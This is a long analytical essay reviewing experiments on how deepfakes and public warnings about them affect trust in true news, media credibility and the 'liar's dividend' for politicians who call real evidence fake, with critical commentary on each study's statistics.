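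Fakes could therefore end people's default belief in clips without making them doubt everything. Someone may briefly consider whether each clip is real and still believe most of them.

Levine's triggers include a speaker's motive to lie, a shifty manner, a statement the listener already knows to be false, and a tip from someone else. Such triggers tend to produce fairly specific doubt. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, people judged statements about sexual harassment, and most of those given no further information believed every statement. Information suggesting a motive to lie lowered belief except when the statement was of high quality, so suspicious participants still took the statement's quality into account.

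Common fakes might be a constant prompt for doubt, because every debunked clip, label and news story about deepfakes suggests that the next clip may be false. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) suggests that something like this is already happening. In this eye-tracking study, viewers' eyes moved in much the same way over real and AI-generated videos, but differently over videos they judged to be real and videos they judged to be fake. The paper concludes that people watch differently once they know that a video can be fake. The comparison supports a weaker claim, because all the viewers were trying to spot AI and differed only in their verdicts. Looking at a clip differently may also have led to the verdict as easily as followed from it.

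The trigger may also wear off. Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues note in *Generative AI and Disinformation* that, in Levine's theory, people who leave the default state eventually return to it. Alarmist articles about generative AI also did not make their 658 Dutch participants more uncertain. A trigger that applies to every clip does not help people decide which one to doubt, and those who can't check them all may stop asking whether they are real. Levine worries more about too little doubt than too much. In *Automated Trust* (2026), he argues that without a trigger people do not consider whether something is true, which leaves them open to misinformation.

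### What one fake does to a viewer

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published an early experiment on deepfakes and doubt in 2020 and summarised it for Good Authority, a political science website. They used a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which a synthetic Barack Obama, voiced by the actor Jordan Peele, calls Donald Trump a rude name. They randomly assigned 2,005 people, a sample resembling the British adult population, to watch one of three versions: a four-second clip of just the insult, a 26-second clip that led up to it, or the full video, in which a split screen reveals Peele doing the voice.

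The researchers then asked viewers whether Obama had ever called Trump this name. About 15% of those who saw the shortest clip said yes, as did 16% of those who saw the longer one and 17% of those who saw the full video. The deceptive clips fooled no more people than the full video, which explained the trick. The clips' main effect was to make people uncertain, with 35% and 37% of their viewers answering "I don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video.

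Researchers often cite this experiment as evidence that deepfakes reduce trust in news, but that part of the result is much weaker. Vaccari and Chadwick found that people who saw a deceptive clip were 8.5 percentage points more likely to answer "I don't know" than people who saw the full video. People who gave that answer trusted news on social media 0.175 points less on a four-step scale, after controlling for their earlier trust. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 0.015 points through uncertainty. The researchers could assign only the clips at random, not uncertainty, so uncertain people may have differed from the others in ways that also affect trust. The deceptive clips had no measurable effect on trust other than through uncertainty (+0.005), so people who saw them ended up trusting the news practically as much as those who saw the full video. The experiment also had no group that saw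 no deepfake. The difference in uncertainty could therefore have arisen because the explanation in the full video reassured people, even if the deceptive clips unsettled no one.

Vaccari and Chadwick worried that uncertainty would lead to distrust, then to cynicism, and finally to carelessness about what people share. They have good evidence of the uncertainty but little evidence of the later steps.

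People sometimes find out later that a clip was fake. *After Deception* (Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou, 2025) tested how that discovery affects trust in audio-visual media. The researchers gave 951 Germans either a real or a fake news item as audio, video or 360-degree video, and measured how credible they found audio-visual media before and after revealing whether the item was fake. People who had received a fake found such media less credible afterward, in all three formats, while credibility ratings stayed the same among those who had received a real item. Because the study measured the same people twice and had a comparison group, it is among the clearest evidence that being taken in by a fake can lower trust in recordings generally.

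The reveal also affected how well people thought they could tell real from fake, even among those who had received authentic news, so just being in an experiment about fakes seems to have had some effect. The credibility question asked about media in general, so the fall is closer to distrust of media as a whole than to disbelief in particular true reports. Participants also learned of the deception within minutes, from the people who had deceived them, whereas someone who reads a correction weeks later may hardly remember the clip.

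AI videos can raise doubt without fooling anyone, according to an experiment at the MIT Media Lab. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 100 participants clearly labelled AI videos and the others human-made ones. Everyone then watched human-made videos. Those who had started with AI videos doubted the later ones more, had less confidence in their own judgements, and felt less socially connected.

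This result comes closest to the common worry, but the study was small. With 50 people in each group, researchers would miss a true effect of 0.5 SD about three times in ten, and small studies that do find an effect tend to exaggerate its size. The second phase also used only real videos, so the experiment cannot show whether participants became suspicious of all videos or better at telling real from fake. They might have doubted new AI videos even more than the real ones.

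Some of the doubt was reasonable, since these participants had just watched a series of AI videos. The experiment did not test whether their suspicion extended to a broadcaster's footage.

Choi (2026), in *The Modality-Congruent Carryover Effect*, tested whether doubt carries over from one story to another. In a two-wave online experiment, participants saw fake celebrity news on social media as text or video. The harder they found it to tell whether the news was authentic, the less confident they became in their judgement. Less confident participants found later, unrelated fake news in the same format less credible and were less inclined to engage with it.

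This result doesn't show blanket distrust, because the later stories were fake and people were right to believe them less. There were no later true stories, so we can't tell whether people would have doubted those too. The more interesting finding is that the effect followed the format. If doubt about video mostly stays with video, it is not a general suspicion, and it would do little harm to a written warning from METR or a statement with a thousand signatures. One experiment with celebrity news is limited evidence, but it counts against the fourth claim in the chain, that doubt spreads from recordings to what experts and companies say.

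### A diet of false headlines

Experiments with a single clip may miss effects that build up as people see many fakes. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024), 2,735 Americans across two online experiments rated the accuracy of a set of headlines, of which 17%, 33%, 50%, 66% or 83% were false. They gave 49,158 ratings, or about 18 each, so each person saw between about three and fifteen false headlines, depending on the set.

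People who saw more false headlines trusted the news less, but they did not rate headlines as less accurate and were no worse at telling true ones from false ones. They did become more overconfident in that ability. In the example, the reader would still believe 70 true and 30 false headlines, but she would report less trust in the news.

The study's history is a reason for caution about claiming that fakes cause blanket distrust. The 2023 preprint by Altay and colleagues, which has the same number of participants and ratings as the published paper, had "Fuels Skepticism in News Judgment" in its title. The published title replaced that phrase with "Fuels Overconfidence". An effect on belief that does not hold from one version of a paper to the next is probably small, if it exists at all.

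General trust in news may be easier to shift than judgements of particular headlines because the question about it is so vague. A person who has just read fifteen false headlines out of eighteen may take "the news" to mean those headlines and answer accordingly. People rarely see such a high share of false headlines in ordinary life unless they look for them. All the groups saw some false headlines, so the study compares more exposure with less and doesn't show how a few fakes would affect someone who had seen none.

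### Do people already doubt true news?

People generally rate true news as more accurate than false news, which suggests that years of seeing fakes have not made them doubt everything. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true headlines and of headlines that fact-checkers had found false. People rated the true news as more accurate in 298 of 303 comparisons, by a large average gap of 1.12 SD. Among the 42,074 people whose individual answers were available, 80% rated true headlines higher than false ones on average.

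That result refutes the idea that people can no longer tell true headlines from false ones. It does not refute blanket distrust, which would lower ratings of both equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. Pfänder and Altay therefore also measured how far people's ratings of true headlines fell short of full belief, and subtracted how far their ratings of false headlines fell short of full disbelief. In the example, this score rises from 0 at the start (30 true headlines rejected, 30 false ones believed) to 20 points after the fakes (40 rejected, 20 believed). Across all the studies it averaged 0.32 SD, meaning that people were somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

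People doubt true news a little too much relative to false news, which is consistent with blanket distrust. But nearly all the studies measured each group only once, so they can't show that fakes caused this pattern. Pfänder and Altay mention several other possible causes, including politicians' attacks on the press and low trust in journalists.

Much of the doubt also depends on whose politics the news suits. People showed no clear bias against headlines that suited their own politics (−0.20 SD, with a margin of error that just includes zero) and a bias of about 0.58 SD against headlines that suited the other side. They could tell true from false about equally well in both cases, but they were more skeptical of the other side's headlines, whether true or false. Doubting news for partisan reasons is different from doubting everything, which is the common worry.

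The bias also seems larger when headlines come with pictures. It was 0.23 SD in studies that used plain text headlines, about 0.45 in those that added a picture, and about 0.56 in those that added a picture and a line or two of the story. People may be suspicious of images, or of anything that looks like a Facebook post. Different researchers ran the different versions, so other differences between their studies may explain the gap.

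The weakest point of these experiments is their choice of headlines. Fact-checkers tend to investigate conspicuous, often outlandish stories, so the false headlines may be easier to reject than a typical falsehood. Three of the papers in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* avoided this problem by collecting headlines from news outlets as they appeared and having people and fact-checkers judge them soon afterwards. Their 10,170 American participants were worse at telling true from false and erred towards believing too much. The scepticism is therefore partly a result of how researchers choose headlines, and it may disappear or reverse with headlines closer to those people actually see.

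The pooled result is not easy to reconcile with Levine, who writes that he has never seen a bias towards disbelief in his own data. His participants mostly judged people talking, while Pfänder and Altay's judged headlines on a screen, which they had no personal reason to trust. Pfänder and Altay suggest that people believe each other by default in conversation because what people say to each other is usually true, and that audiences may not expect the same of news. The three papers with fresh headlines also fit Levine's account better than the pooled result does. AI-risk warnings fall between the two cases, because a person speaks them but most of the public reads them in headlines.

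### Outside a single sitting

Nearly all of these experiments took place online in one session, with material that the researchers chose and participants could not scroll past. One exception, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, followed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands through three surveys over a week in 2021. The deepfakes harmed politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised that they were fake. The team did not measure trust in news, but its result points away from universal doubt, because people seem to have held the clip against the politician while knowing that it was false.

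Observational studies cover longer periods. *Misinformation in action* combined repeated surveys with records of what people did online. People who came across more fake news trusted mainstream media less, whichever party they supported. Moderates and conservatives who came across more of it also had more confidence in political institutions, at a time when their side was in power. If fake news caused both differences, it shifted some people's trust from the media to political institutions. But distrustful people may also seek out fake news, and repeated surveys only partly correct for this.

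The most realistic test was a field experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected Munich daily, which Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) describe in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers took a short quiz. The treatment group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had made. The control group saw similar pictures, all real, and had to say in which country each was taken. Readers got 28% of the AI quiz right, compared with 88% of the country quiz.

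Concern about misinformation rose by 0.31 standard deviations (SD) in the treatment group. Trust fell for every outlet measured, from the *Süddeutsche* and public television to TikTok, but only by about 0.05 SD each. A combined index of trust in all the outlets fell by 0.09 SD. Trust in the *Süddeutsche* fell from 2.91 to about 2.89 out of 3.

Among the roughly 6,000 readers whose browsing the researchers could follow, the treatment group visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than the control group over the next three days, but this effect faded within about three weeks. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 1.1 percentage points more of the treatment group were still subscribers, and their cancellation rate was roughly a third lower.

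Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which AI makes every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper can protect its readers from some of the damage. Readers trust the newspaper slightly less but have more reason to use it, because other sources have lost more reliability. Their study is the best evidence so far that doubt about pictures can lead people to well-known, reputable sources.

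The sample limits how widely this result applies. About 94% of those who took the quiz already subscribed to the paper, and they trusted it almost as much as the scale allowed. A quiz like this might only make people more cynical if they have no newspaper they trust to turn to. One of the researchers also works for the *Süddeutsche*, which benefits if the finding is right. In February 2026 the team surveyed 1,683 different people and found no effect on concern (−0.02 SD) or on trust in any outlet. People may already have known by then what the quiz showed them.

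## Does being warned about fakes lower belief in true reports?

Public warnings about deepfakes are AI-risk warnings, since their point is that AI can do serious harm. Unlike most other AI-risk warnings, they give people a reason to doubt the news, where most people hear about the other risks. A newspaper might report on Monday that AI can fake anybody's voice and on Tuesday that METR has found AI research speeding up at Anthropic. If the first story makes readers doubt what they read, fewer of them will believe the second.

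Warnings may also reach more people than fakes do. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, searched five popular American news sites for "deepfake" in 2021 and got 11,700 results, of which 62.5% contained words such as "threat", "danger" or "risk". By comparison, 4.1% of the people in Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment had already seen the synthetic Obama video. Experiments on such warnings have mostly used political videos and general news, so applying their results to news about AI risk is an extrapolation.

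### A warning above a real video

Ternovski and colleagues ran two online experiments in 2020. For one, they filmed an actor playing a politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment, and then made a deepfake of the same speech. About 1,400 Americans watched one version or the other. Half saw a few lines above the clip warning that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. Everyone then rated, from −3 to +3, how far they agreed that the clip was a deepfake.

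The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points (about 0.3 SD) and of the real clip by 0.73 points (about 0.5 SD). The difference between these effects could be due to chance. Warned viewers were more suspicious of whichever clip they saw, but no better at telling the real one from the fake.

The other experiment used a genuine clip from a 2002 debate in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose, an unusual position in his party. The researchers showed the clip, with or without the warning, to 1,925 people who knew that he was a Republican. The warning raised the share who thought it was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. The share with no opinion fell from 45.9% to 40.6%, so some viewers moved to outright disbelief, whereas Vaccari and Chadwick's Obama clip had mainly made people uncertain. Warned viewers were also 14.1 percentage points less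 likely to say that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

These effects are probably larger than those of a typical news story about deepfakes. The warning appeared directly above the clip, so viewers could reasonably think it referred to that clip. Outside the experiment, hours or days may pass between hearing about deepfakes and seeing a real video. The researchers also chose the Romney clip because it was surprising, and surprising clips are easier to doubt. The result applies best when a platform or presenter puts a general caution next to surprising footage, which is roughly what would happen to the hypothetical leaked video from the AI company.

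### Articles, posts and lessons

In *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023) had 1,305 Americans read an article and then rate the credibility of four true headlines from 0 to 100. People who had read a warning that misinformation is everywhere gave the headlines lower ratings than a control group who had read about the restoration of a painting. People who had read a false article followed by a fact-check did not rate the headlines detectably lower than the control group.

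Another group read that misinformation can be harmful but is fairly rare. They rated the headlines about the same as the control group did, and higher than the people who read the alarming message. This suggests that warnings might do less damage if they also tell people how common misinformation is. But the experiment used only true headlines, so it cannot show whether the alarming message also made people doubt false ones.

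*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Depending on their group, participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page containing fact-checks, tips on spotting false or biased news, or news coverage of the misinformation problem. They then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones.

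The news coverage is the closest of these to a typical deepfake warning. In the United States, it lowered belief in the false claims by 0.14 points on a four-point scale (about 0.17 SD) and belief in the true claims by 0.13 points (about 0.18 SD). The two drops are nearly equal, which is what blanket distrust means. In Poland, it lowered belief in true claims by the same 0.13 points and left people worse at telling true from false. The effects in Hong Kong were too small to distinguish from chance.

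In this study, coverage of misinformation in both the United States and Poland raised doubt about true claims just as much when it also explained how rare misinformation is. The two versions of the coverage differed only slightly, though, and more than a third of participants failed a question that checked whether they had noticed what they were reading.

When the team questioned the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, so a single warning seems to have worn off by then. But people who follow the news may get a new warning every week, and repeated warnings could have a different effect.

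None of the warnings in these two studies was about AI. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people learn what generative AI can do. The experiment, run in November 2023, randomly assigned 897 Canadians to one of three groups. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another watched how the same tools could produce a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. The control group watched nothing. Everyone then looked at eight news items with pictures, half of them AI-generated and false, and said whether each event had happened.

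The Putin video raised the odds of answering "no" by 16%, or about four percentage points at the rates in this study, and did so for both real and false news. It did not improve people's ability to tell them apart, which was barely better than guessing in the control group too. When asked for their thoughts, most people who had watched it said they were scared, and some said they didn't know "what to believe anymore". Results for the potato video fell between those for the Putin video and no video, and were not clearly different from either.

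The statistical evidence for the 16% is fairly weak. The analysis treats over 7,000 answers as if each came from a different person, although each person gave eight, and this makes the result look more certain than it is. When the team calculated a signal-detection score for each person's tendency to answer "fake", the three groups did not differ significantly. The result is in the same direction as the American and Polish ones, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

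Teaching can work better than warning. A researcher writing in the Conway Daily Sun reports that both written information and interactive games made people better at spotting political deepfakes. This doesn't show that people still believed real clips, since a viewer who calls every clip fake will spot all the fakes. A meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) cited by Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025) in *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation* is more reassuring. It found that inoculation, in which people get a warning together with a small dose of the deception and an explanation of how it works, improved both their judgements of true information and their discernment by about 0.2 SD each. The pooled studies dealt with specific claims, and Dobber and colleagues doubt that the result extends to general lessons about fakes.

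### Do warnings damage trust in journalism?

Dobber and colleagues found that people relied less on journalists after a warning about fakes. They had expected people to rely on them more, because journalists check things for a living. In June 2023 they gave 658 Dutch adults a short article that resembled those on the well-known news site Nu.nl. Five groups read about generative AI, in versions that were neutral, alarmist, focused on what society could lose, focused on what it could gain, or reassuring. A control group read about older workers.

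The alarmist article lowered trust in journalism by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale (about 0.37 SD), and the one about losses lowered it by 0.35 points (about 0.29 SD). The other three articles had no significant effect. Readers of the negative articles were no less certain in their judgements of four news pictures, two of which were AI-generated, and no more inclined to use or pay for journalism. Their opinion of journalists in general did fall, which is the more worrying result for AI-risk warnings because the public mostly hears those through journalists.

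This study's two significant results are weaker evidence than they appear. The study made 25 comparisons, testing five articles against the control on five outcomes, including scepticism and cynicism about journalism. About one comparison would look significant by chance, and neither of the two significant results would remain so after a strict correction for the number of tests. In the study's favour, the two articles that had an effect were the two negative ones, and both changed trust in the same direction.

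Thorson (2024), in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, found that news about misinformation can also raise trust in the media. In 2019 she showed 3,507 Americans either headlines about misinformation, headlines about elections, or no headlines. The misinformation headlines, such as one about Google's plans to fight fake news, raised trust in the media by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale (0.14 SD). They also raised people's estimates of how much news on social media is false and lowered their estimates for newspapers.

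In a second, nationally representative study of 2,118 people, the only treatment was a question about how closely they were following news about misinformation, which some answered before rating their trust in different media and others afterwards. Those who answered it first trusted news on social media less and print news more, and they estimated that 27.6% of print news was misinformation, compared with 30.3% in the other group.

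Thorson thinks that reading about misinformation reminds people what professional journalists do. In a small exploratory study, she asked 240 people how they decide which news sources to trust. Of those who had read headlines about misinformation, 58% mentioned professional standards such as checking sources, compared with 45% of those who had read election headlines. They were also less likely to mention bias (14% compared with 23%).

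It also matters whom the coverage blames. Thorson analysed more than 800 articles about misinformation in major American news outlets and found that about two-thirds held social media wholly or partly responsible. Adding the words "on social media" to her survey question made no difference, which suggests that people already associated misinformation with social media. This may explain why her results differ from the Dutch ones. A story about fake news on Facebook leaves people other sources to trust, but a story about AI that can fake anything does not, since newspapers can also be fooled by fake pictures. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the results could also differ because of differences between the countries or between headlines and full articles.

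### Less trust and more reading

Only the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment also recorded what people did afterwards. Campante and colleagues found that the quiz on AI pictures slightly lowered trust in news, but readers visited the newspaper's pages more often and cancelled fewer subscriptions. The figures in their July 2026 slides are nearly the same as those in their 2025 working paper.

A numerical example shows how trust can fall while reading rises. In the model from Campante and colleagues, people use an outlet less when its errors have a larger variance, which is the average squared distance between its reports and the truth. AI adds Δ to the variance of an outlet that doesn't check its material, but only a fraction α of Δ to the variance of one that does.

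Suppose, for illustration, that a reader combines a newspaper with variance 1 and a social media feed with variance 4, and that their errors are unrelated. To keep her own error as small as possible, she should weight each source by one divided by its variance. The newspaper's share of the weight is then

(1/1) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.80

Now fakes add 4 to the feed's variance, while the newspaper lets through a tenth of that (α = 0.1). The newspaper's variance rises to 1.4, so she is right to trust it less than before. But the feed's variance has doubled to 8, and the newspaper's share becomes

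(1/1.4) / (1/1.4 + 1/8) = 0.85

If the newspaper let through half of the extra error, its variance would rise to 3 and its share would fall to 0.73, even though it would still be far more accurate than the feed. In this example it gains only if α, the fraction of the extra error it lets through, is below 0.25, the ratio of the two original variances. So to benefit from fakes, the newspaper has to be more accurate than the alternatives and also keep out most of the new fakes, and readers have to notice that it does.

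Some details of the experiment fit this account. Readers who found the quiz hard became more concerned than those who found it easy, and their visits rose more (by 0.12 a day, compared with 0.02). But difficulty was self-reported, not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. People made the extra visits directly rather than through social media, and the visits were not to sports articles or to more articles about AI. Readers who normally read little about politics increased their visits more than those who read a lot about it (by 0.14 a day, compared with 0.05), and they also looked at more political and economic news.

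A quiz about AI pictures might be more entertaining than one about countries, so the researchers also compared the treatment group with subscribers who had taken neither quiz. The increase in visits was similar, and the gain in retention was larger, at about 2.5 points, so it is unlikely that the country quiz had merely put the control group off. This comparison is weaker, however, because people who take a quiz may be keener on the newspaper than people who skip it.

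The effect on subscriptions was small. Among the 6,158 subscribers in that analysis, a difference of 1.2 percentage points (margin of error about 0.3 to 2.1) means fewer than 40 cancellations avoided. Readers also did not say they would pay more for the newspaper after the AI quiz. Campante and colleagues still estimate that the better retention is worth €456,000 a year to the *Süddeutsche*, so newspapers have a commercial as well as a public-spirited reason to warn readers about fakes.

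Heavy readers account for nearly all of the measured rise in visits. They made about 0.26 more visits a day, on an average of 11.5. Light readers showed practically no change, although the quiz worried both groups equally. But light readers visited only about once every three days, so a 2.5% rise in their visits would be too small to detect in this sample. The data therefore cannot show whether warnings also lead occasional readers to visit the newspaper more.

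The February 2026 survey found no effect on concern or trust. If people already knew by then how good AI pictures had become, that knowledge had not made them more worried, since average concern was 5.4 out of 6, compared with 5.6 in the 2025 sample. The samples differ, so this comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to treat the 0.3 SD rise in concern as a fixed effect of showing people AI pictures.

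### Blanket distrust or a move between sources?

Warnings about fakes seem to make people more doubtful of individual reports, whether true or false. In the American studies, the increase in doubt was similar for true and false material, typically around 0.2 SD, and the Canadian result leans the same way. The added doubt lasted less than a week in the one study that measured its duration.

For news outlets, the findings depend on what the researchers measured. In the *Süddeutsche* experiment, stated trust fell by about the same amount for nearly every source: 0.06 SD for the newspaper itself, 0.05 for public television, 0.07 for the tabloid *Bild* and 0.04 for TikTok. These similar drops also suggest blanket distrust, but the true loss of confidence may have been larger for the platforms, because readers had rated TikTok and X at about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 3 and could hardly trust them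 less. Thorson's American participants moved their trust from social media to print, and the *Süddeutsche* subscribers changed what they read in a way that their answers about trust would not have predicted.

These results suggest that a warning about fakes makes most people slightly more doubtful of everything for a short time, and makes some people rely more on a source they already trust. For news of AI risk, the second effect would help if people turn to newspapers that report it carefully. There is less reason for optimism about people without such a newspaper. The Dutch participants came from the general public, not from one paper's subscribers, and the alarming articles lowered their trust in journalism without making them want to use it more.

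## The liar's dividend: calling real evidence fake

People embarrassed by a genuine recording benefit when the public doubts recordings. The American legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend in a 2019 article on deepfakes. Before deepfakes, a politician caught on tape could hardly deny what it showed and usually had to apologise. Once people know that software can fabricate a tape, the politician can say this one is fake, and some people will believe that or at least hesitate. If Chesney and Citron are right, warnings about deepfakes also help liars by teaching people that a tape may be fake.

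The third claim in the chain, that politicians benefit from doubt, rests on this argument. Supporting that claim requires evidence that politicians' denials work better because people know about fakes. Evidence that denials work is not enough, since politicians denied true stories long before anyone could blame AI.

### Two ways to call a story fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, describe two strategies in which someone not only denies a story but also explains why a false story might be circulating.

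Informational uncertainty is the strategy of saying that nobody can know what is real any more. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and that people should be patient. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "We are living in a fake news era," a reply that could be given to any report. Such statements raise the listener's estimate of how much evidence is fake, the quantity π in the formula for clips that pass a detector.

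Oppositional rallying is the strategy of saying that one's enemies made the story up. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, used it in 2017 to dismiss audio tapes of himself making derogatory comments about women and Black people. He called them "phony, engineered tapes" and accused his opponents of releasing them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony, although experts had confirmed that the tapes were real. Such an accusation gives supporters someone to be angry with and a reason not to think about the tapes.

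Schiff and colleagues expected the strategy of creating uncertainty to sway people in the political middle, who have no strong reason to believe either side, and the strategy of talking about enemies to sway the politician's own party.

### Five experiments with real scandals

They tested this on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a real story in which a politician said something insensitive or embarrassing, mostly about race, ethnicity or gender. According to the study's *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”*, the politicians were Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, both Democrats, and Tim James and Todd Akin, both Republicans. None held office or was running for it, because the researchers did not want to influence a real vote.

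Participants then saw the politician's response, which the researchers had written. It called the story "false and misleading" rather than "fake news", which had proved polarising in a pilot study. For videos, the politician said the clip was a deepfake. A control group saw no response, as if the politician had kept quiet. Everyone then rated their agreement that they would support the politician, defend him, vote for him and donate to him, and the researchers combined the four ratings into one index.

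| Study | Date and participants | Compared with | Change in support, in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2021, 2,503 | Silence | Text: uncertainty +0.19, rallying +0.15. Video: no clear change |
| 2 | April 2021, 2,518 | Silence | Text: uncertainty +0.08 (borderline), rallying positive |
| 3 | October 2021, 2,996 | Apology | Text: uncertainty +0.10, plain denial no clear change |
| 4 | November 2022, 4,432 | Silence | Text: uncertainty +0.24, rallying +0.21. Video: rallying +0.14, uncertainty no clear change |
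| 5 | November 2022, 2,838 | Silence | Text: both positive |

The pooled gain over silence for text reports was 0.17 SD for informational uncertainty and 0.21 SD for oppositional rallying. These effects are modest, but a single short statement produced them. In Study 1, 44% of those who read the story and no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read either claim of misinformation.

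In Study 5, many people who stopped opposing the politician seem to have moved only to the middle of the scale, judging by the full spread of answers in the *Supporting Material*. Among independents, support for the politician rose from 16% to about 21% with either strategy, while the share who neither agreed nor disagreed rose from 31% to 44% with uncertainty and 47% with rallying. In the politician's own party, support rose from 31% to 40% with uncertainty and 49% with rallying. Support did not rise in the opposing party, although fewer people there disagreed strongly.

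Calling real evidence fake could help a politician in a close race, since winning back their own party's voters matters and lukewarm voters on the other side may stay home. But the average effect across everyone probably overstates the gain in votes.

For video, only one of the four tests was positive. Neither strategy helped in Study 1, and the differences from text were barely statistically significant. In Study 4, rallying worked, but uncertainty again did not. Part of the gap between text and video may come from the wording. Calling a video a deepfake implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one, which is a bolder claim than saying a written story is wrong.

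### Did people stop believing the story?

If the dividend works as Chesney and Citron suppose, people should support the politician more because they doubt the evidence. The experiments only partly support this. In Studies 1, 2 and 4, claims of misinformation did not clearly reduce belief in the scandal. The researchers suspected this was because their question was ambiguous. It asked whether participants believed "the story about the politician", which could mean the original report or the politician's version of events.

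In Study 5, the researchers asked instead whether the politician "really said" the words in the report. Of those who saw no response, 44% agreed, compared with 36% of those who saw the uncertainty claim and 35% of those who saw the rallying claim. More people also chose the middle of the scale. The new question was clearer, and a separate, preplanned analysis of how much each person's belief changed gave similar results.

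Study 2 is harder to explain. Among people who saw the uncertainty claim, there was almost no correlation between saying they believed it and believing the scandal. Some people may agree with whatever they have just read, and others may like a politician who stands up to the press, whether or not he is telling the truth. Survey answers about belief may also not be very reliable. Schiff and colleagues leave all three possibilities open.

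In all four studies that compared the two, people trusted the media no less after a politician called a story fake than after the politician stayed silent. This matters for the fourth claim in the chain because doubt spreading from one story to the whole press would be a step towards doubting experts. Only 23% to 33% of the control groups said they trusted the media, but trust could have fallen further. In Study 3, trust was 0.12 SD lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the press got the story right. These results concern a single denial, and repeated denials over many years might have a different effect.

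Study 2 also tested a remedy. Some participants saw the uncertainty claim followed by a non-partisan fact-checking organisation's statement that the politician had made the comments as originally reported. With the fact-check, the politician's gain fell from 0.08 SD to about zero. That is encouraging, but the gain was so small that there was little for the fact-check to remove. Participants also saw no reply to the fact-check, whereas in politics someone usually replies.

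The design probably exaggerates the dividend in another way. To keep text and video comparable, the researchers removed news banners and most other signs of who had reported the story. Harris argues that people judge a video mainly by its source, and here the only identifiable source was the politician. A reader who knows that three newspapers have the same tape has more reason to doubt the denial. The choice of scandals could lead the study to understate the dividend, since voters may be more willing to excuse a politician who is still on the ballot.

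### Did fakes create the dividend?

Study 3 comes closest to answering this. Participants read about a scandal and then saw the uncertainty claim, a plain denial or an apology. Support was 0.10 SD higher after the uncertainty claim than after the apology (p = 0.012). The plain denial did not clearly produce more support than the apology (p = 0.252).

The results of Study 3 are not enough to conclude that mentioning misinformation is what makes a denial work. The uncertainty claim outperformed the other denial by only 0.06 SD (p = 0.167). If the two worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this big about one time in six. The margin of error runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.15 SD, so blaming misinformation could add nothing, or it could add nearly as much as the whole gain over silence in the other studies. To detect a true difference of 0.06 SD four times out of five, a study would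 need about 4,400 people per group, and Study 3 had about 1,000.

Schiff and colleagues offer two interpretations of this result. Liars today may gain no more than liars always did, or knowledge of fakes may have also made plain denials more effective, because people who hear "I never said that" now think of deepfakes without prompting. Their experiment cannot show which is right, and one that could would be hard to design because it would need participants who have never heard of fake news.

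Other evidence in the five studies weakly favours the first reading. If knowledge of deepfakes drove the dividend, the effect should be largest for recordings, which deepfakes have made less reliable, but it was largest for text, which people could always dispute. Dastis, Assad and Fouts also made their claims in 2017, before most people had heard of deepfakes.

The change between Studies 1 and 4 points the other way. In February 2021, 22% of participants had not heard of software that makes fake videos. By November 2022 only 8% had not, and the rallying strategy now worked against video. The gain of 0.14 SD seems unlikely to be due to chance, but other things also changed between the studies. Study 4 took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling runs high. It also recruited from a different panel, where 96% of people passed both attention checks, compared with about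 40% in the other studies, and only 12% were Republicans.

### A later test with video

Early in 2024, when deepfakes had improved and become better known, Grohmann, Halle and Appel found a large liar's dividend for video in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. They suspected that Schiff and colleagues had given up on video too soon, because participants in those American studies had rated half of the videos as somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have seen before.

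Their online experiment used genuine footage of two American state politicians slurring words and pausing oddly during speeches. The politicians were Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, and Robin Comey, a Connecticut Democrat. The German participants were asked to imagine finding the clip on social media with the claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake, using the uncertainty strategy.

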